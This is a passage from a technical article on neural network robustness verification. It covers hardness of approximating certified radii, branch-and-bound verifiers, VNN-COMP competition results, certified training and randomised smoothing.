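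The radius can still be hard to compute when a region has few pieces, if those pieces are hard to list. Kantchelian and colleagues built a tree ensemble from a 3SAT formula. If the formula has only one satisfying assignment, the ensemble's "yes" region is a single box, and finding that box means finding the assignment.

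## What a fast and sound verifier can promise

If P ≠ NP, no fast and sound verifier for ReLU networks can always certify a radius within a factor of 100 of the true radius, or even within a factor of a million. Soundness still guarantees that the certified radius is never too large. For a single input, we can also bound how far the certified radius falls short, but only after running the verifier.

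### From a promise to an algorithm

In the radius network built from a Positive Cut graph with R = 1 and η = 0.01, the ℓ∞ radius at the origin is at most 0.005 if the graph has a positive cut and above 1 if it doesn't. A sound verifier certifies a radius of at most 0.005 in the first case, and the promise forces it to certify at least 0.01 in the second. One run of the verifier would therefore decide whether the graph has a positive cut, which is an NP-complete problem. For any other factor α, the same argument works with η = 1/α.

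The argument applies only to verifiers that are sound and guarantee an approximation ratio, and existing fast verifiers don't guarantee one. The triangle graph with weights 1, −2 and −2 has no positive cut, so its true radius is 1.003. The triangle relaxation certifies only 0.005, an approximation ratio of about 200, and a smaller η would make the ratio larger. Another verifier may handle this graph well, but if P ≠ NP, every fast and sound verifier certifies far less than the true radius on some graph.

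### Dropping one premise at a time

The impossibility result assumes a polynomial-time verifier whose guarantee holds for every network and every input, with an approximation factor fixed in advance.

Without the time limit, a complete verifier achieves a factor of 1. Its running time may double with every additional hidden unit.

A fast and sound verifier can also promise a good approximation factor if it handles only a restricted class of models. For sums of decision stumps, the factor can be as close to 1 as one likes, and for mirrored networks, the SDP has a factor below 1.78 at the origin. But users need to be able to check that their model belongs to the class. A program can check whether a tree ensemble has large spread just by comparing thresholds, whereas no comparable test exists for "networks trained on real data".

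Restricting the inputs helps less than one might expect. The hard networks so far have a single hard starting input, the origin, but a dead zone spreads the difficulty to a whole box of inputs. Before the Positive Cut network, pass each coordinate through

$$\max(0,\, x_i - \rho) - \max(0,\, -x_i - \rho),$$

which is 0 between −ρ and ρ. All inputs in the box of half-width ρ then look the same to the later layers. If the graph has a positive cut, the radius at each of these inputs is at most 2ρ + η/2. If not, it is at least R. With R = 1 and ρ = η = 0.004, the two values are 0.01 and 1, so any factor below 100 is hard to achieve at every input in the box. If a test set lies inside such a box, a promise about most test inputs is as hard to keep as one about all of them.

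The theorem rules out even factors that grow exponentially with the size of the network. The remaining option is to calculate a factor for each input after seeing the results.

### A guarantee for one input

A certificate gives a lower bound r on the radius, and a successful attack gives an upper bound u. Since $r \le r_0 \le u$,

$$\frac{r_0}{r} \le \frac{u}{r}.$$

The quotient on the right limits the error of the certificate at this input, and it needs no assumption about the network.

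For the network max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂), suppose again that the decision at the origin flips when the output reaches 4. Fast-Lin certifies an ℓ∞ radius of 1.33. An attack that raises both inputs equally reaches the boundary at (2, 2), so the quotient is 1.5. No attack can succeed at a smaller radius, so 1.5 is also the exact approximation ratio. A worse attack that changes only x₂ reaches the boundary at a radius of 4, which gives a quotient of 3. This is still a valid upper bound on the approximation ratio, but we can't tell from the quotient alone that the worse attack doubled it.

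If an estimate of the radius is enough and no certificate is needed, one can use the geometric mean $\sqrt{ru}$, which is within a factor of $\sqrt{u/r}$ of the true radius. With the worse attack, the estimate is 2.31 and is guaranteed to be within a factor of 1.73 of the true radius, which is 2.

If P ≠ NP, no pairing of a fast attack with a fast verifier can always produce a small quotient, because the verifier's bound would then always be within a small factor of the true radius, which is impossible for a fast verifier. On the networks tested by Salman et al. and Weng et al., the quotients ranged from about 1.5 to 16.

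### Are trained networks easier?

NP-hardness doesn't predict how a verifier performs on trained networks. People often make this point by saying that nobody deploys networks built from graphs or logical formulas. The network in the theorem may depend on the verifier, whereas people don't ordinarily train networks to defeat a particular verifier.

But to turn this reply into a promise, one has to name a property that trained networks have and hard networks lack. Soltanalian's noise theorem rules out one plausible candidate for exact verification, assuming that NP is not contained in BPP. The candidate is that hard networks rely on exact coincidences between weights, which random initialisation and noisy training data would destroy. If they did, a little random noise on every weight should make any network easy to verify, which the theorem disproves.

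The clause network's largest output is m/3 for a satisfiable formula and at most 3m/10 otherwise, which leaves a margin of m/60 on each side of the threshold. The proof compares this margin with the most that the noise can do. If a weight or bias of a hidden unit changes by Δ, the unit's value changes by at most Δ, because all inputs lie between 0 and 1. The noisy output weights are clipped to lie between −2 and 2, so the output changes by at most 2Δ. For the other parameters the factor is at most 1. These factors add up to at most 23m over the whole network. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ has an average absolute value of about 0.8σ, so at the theorem's noise level, σ = 2⁻¹¹, the output shifts by at most

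$$0.8 \times 2^{-11} \times 23m \approx 0.009m$$

on average. This is about half the margin of m/60 ≈ 0.017m. Because the shift is a sum of many independent terms, it rarely reaches twice its average, so the noise rarely changes the answer.

If an exact verifier took polynomial time on average over the noise, one could solve 3SAT by building the clause network, adding noise and running the verifier for up to 100 times its average running time. The verifier would fail to finish in at most 1 per cent of runs. Imperfect sampling of the noise adds at most another 1 percentage point to the failure rate, and for formulas of at least 64 clauses the noise changes the answer in fewer than 0.04 per cent of cases.

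The noise level in the theorem is conservative. Soltanalian also added noise to small blocks of eight clauses and computed the exact maxima. At a standard deviation of 0.042, about 86 times the theorem's level, the answer remained correct in 69.5 per cent of cases with one block and in 99.1 per cent with 128 blocks combined. At 0.063, the noise biased the maxima, and adding more blocks no longer brought the rate close to 100 per cent.

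### What the noise theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns exact verification, but its margin argument also applies to very accurate approximation of the output. The noise shifts the output by at most 0.012m, except with probability below $e^{-0.4m}$. The largest output is then at least 0.321m for a satisfiable formula and at most 0.312m otherwise, so approximating the largest output within 2 per cent would still distinguish the two cases.

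This argument can't rule out a factor of 2, and the networks used to prove the exponential factors no longer do so once noise of this size is added. So a fast verifier with a moderate factor on all noisy networks may still exist. The theorem doesn't rule out any fixed factor for the robustness radius, because when the formula is unsatisfiable, the unit box contains no adversarial example, but one may lie just outside it.

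The theorem also does not rule out fast algorithms for trained networks that have, for example, a large margin or only a few unstable units. With $k$ unstable units, there are at most $2^k$ on/off patterns to check, however large the network is.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound is not limited to polynomial time, but it aims to avoid enumerating every activation pattern. It first computes a bound for the whole ball, using a method that is quick to run. If the bound is too loose, the verifier picks an unstable unit, creates one subproblem with the unit on and one with it off, and bounds each separately.

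In the example with two hidden units, the verifier needs an upper bound below 4 to prove that the ball of radius 1.9 is safe, but its first bound is 5.7. It splits on the first unit, and the bound falls to 3.8 when that unit is off but stays at 5.7 when it is on. The verifier then splits the remaining case on the second unit and gets 3.8 in both subproblems. The three finished subproblems cover all four on/off patterns, so the ball is safe. Together with the attack at distance 2, this result lowers the quotient from 1.5 to 1.05.

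The verifier α,β-CROWN uses this approach and runs its bound propagation on a graphics processor. It won the annual verification competition in both 2025 and 2026. Each instance in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool has to prove the property or supply a counterexample. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report these results for the 3,373 instances of the regular track:

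| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Share of instances settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78% |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 46% |

SuperSimple runs an attack and then bound propagation, without splitting. It found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27 per cent as many proofs, partly because it ran on 17 benchmarks and the winner ran on 24. Vibecheck, the runner-up, is a new verifier that its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

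Exact verification has become much faster on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks from the Reluplex paper. Some of the original checks took days or never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

Other benchmarks are still difficult. For two image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the proposers removed most of the images that plain bound propagation could verify. The winner settled 80 per cent of the remaining 200 instances, while SuperSimple proved none of them.

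*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 instances and the runner-up, NeuralSAT, settled 2,437. The two years used different benchmarks, so the totals don't measure progress. They don't measure an approximation ratio either, because each instance concerns one fixed property. The participants also vote on which benchmarks enter the regular track.

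### Soundness in practice

A proof that an algorithm is sound doesn't guarantee that a program implementing it is sound. In 2026, the organisers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT and one from α,β-CROWN as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample.

Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another, because the hardware rounded differently. In 2026, the organisers therefore required every counterexample to satisfy the input constraints exactly. If its output met the conditions only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that found it still received its points, but the organisers didn't use it to penalise a tool that had proved the property.

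One participant, SobolBox, isn't sound even in theory. It searches for the extreme outputs and reports a property as true if none of the outputs it finds violate it. The organisers counted 55 of its answers as incorrect in 2025, or 437 if they allowed counterexamples a tolerance of one millionth. In the long term, the organisers want to require every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

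### Training for verifiability

Developers can also train a network so that a verifier will succeed on it. MTL-IBP, for example, minimises a mixture of two losses, one computed on adversarial examples and the other from interval bounds. For the 2026 competition, Kaulen proposed six image classifiers trained this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The proved share plus the undecided share is an upper limit on the share of images that the network classifies correctly and robustly.

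| Images and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Accuracy | Proved robust | Undecided | True robust share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0–72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3–74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 35.5–36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 34.6–35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 27.8–30.2% |
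| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 28.4–32.4% |

Training for a radius of 8/255 makes networks less accurate. They classify fewer than 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with well over 90 per cent after ordinary training. However, the verifier can determine how robust they are with little uncertainty.

At 2/255 the comparison between the two networks is inconclusive. The wide network has a lower proved share, but its range includes the standard network's entire range, so it could be more robust. The undecided images alone took about 35 days of computing time across the six networks.

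Training can make verification succeed more often without putting a network in a class with a proven approximation factor. Ladner and colleagues selected 60 instances from these six networks for the competition, including 36 instances that had taken over 100 seconds or timed out. The winning verifier settled 38 of the 60.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing certifies a different classifier. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs the original classifier f on every noisy copy, and returns the most frequent decision. Call this new classifier g. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if f decides "yes" on noisy copies of $x_0$ with probability p > 1/2, then g keeps its decision at every ℓ2 distance below

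$$\sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

This holds because moving the input by δ can lower the probability of "yes" from p to no less than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|/\sigma)$. Among all regions that start with probability p, a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to the move loses the most, and its probability falls to this value. The bound stays above 1/2 up to the stated distance. The proof assumes nothing about the structure of f, so it works for networks of any size and depth.

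In practice p has to be estimated from samples, so the certificate has a small probability of being wrong. If f returns "yes" on all of 1,000 noisy copies, then p is at least 0.9931 with 99.9 per cent confidence, and the certified radius is 2.46σ. With 100,000 copies, it is 3.81σ. A hundred times as much computation therefore increases the radius by only 55 per cent, even when f returns the same answer on every copy. At this confidence level, at most one in 1,000 certificates would be false on average.

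The certificate doesn't apply to f, and the certified radius isn't guaranteed to be within any fixed factor of g's true radius. Suppose f takes one number as input and outputs "no" on evenly spaced stripes that cover a tenth of the line and are much narrower than σ. Then p is about 0.9 everywhere. The smoothed classifier g always outputs "yes", so its true radius is infinite, but the certified radius is 1.28σ. The radius of f is at most the distance to the next stripe, which may be thousands of times smaller than σ.

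The smoothed classifier also needs many evaluations for every decision, and the noise tends to reduce its accuracy. For ℓ∞ changes to d inputs, the certified radius is the ℓ2 radius divided by √d. With 784 pixels and σ = 0.5, for example, an ℓ2 radius of 1.9 becomes an ℓ∞ radius of 0.068.

### What "tight" means in published claims

Verification papers often call their bounds tight or optimal. Whether such a claim limits the error in the radius depends on what they compare the bound with.

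Weng and colleagues call their certified radii tight and report that, on small networks, the exact radius is within 2 to 3 times the certified one. They measured this ratio on particular networks, and their theorem shows that, if P ≠ NP, their method cannot guarantee any constant factor for all networks. For larger networks, they report a gap of at most 35 per cent, and usually about 10 per cent, between their bounds and those from linear programming, which can themselves be far from the true radius.

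Salman and colleagues use "optimal" to mean the best convex relaxation of a single layer, and they stress that this isn't the best relaxation of the whole network.

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on ℓ2 verification, calls the linear bounds of α-CROWN "exactly tight". This means tight over the box of values that the method allows at the inputs to a layer's ReLUs, but the network may be unable to produce most of that box. For example, when x₁ and x₂ each range from −1 to 1, the minimum of −max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂) is −2, and α-CROWN's bounds attain it. If the network can only produce points in the unit disc, the true minimum is about −1.41.

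The earlier method, SDP-CROWN, adds an ellipsoid to the box, but the ellipsoid's axes must be parallel to the coordinate axes. If a layer maps each point (x₁, x₂) of the unit disc to (x₁ + 0.9x₂, 0.9x₁ + x₂), the result is a thin, tilted ellipse that extends 1.9 from its centre in one direction and 0.1 in the other. SDP-CROWN encloses it in a circle of radius 1.9, which is 19 times too wide in the narrow direction. The new method keeps the tilted ellipse and also optimises the slopes of the linear bounds. In deeper layers, its bounds still include errors from earlier layers.

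On five networks, the new method verified between 17 and 57.5 percentage points more inputs than the best earlier methods, or between 27 and 63.5 points more with branch and bound. These are large practical gains, but they compare verifiers at a fixed radius. They don't guarantee that the radius the method can verify on another network will be within a given factor of the true radius.

The doubly non-negative relaxation of Zhang and colleagues comes closer to establishing the exact output bound, which it usually matched on their small test networks. But their certificate of global optimality applies only to the relaxation, whose optimum can differ from the network's true minimum. On a network too large for an exact solver, one would again have to run an attack to bound the error.
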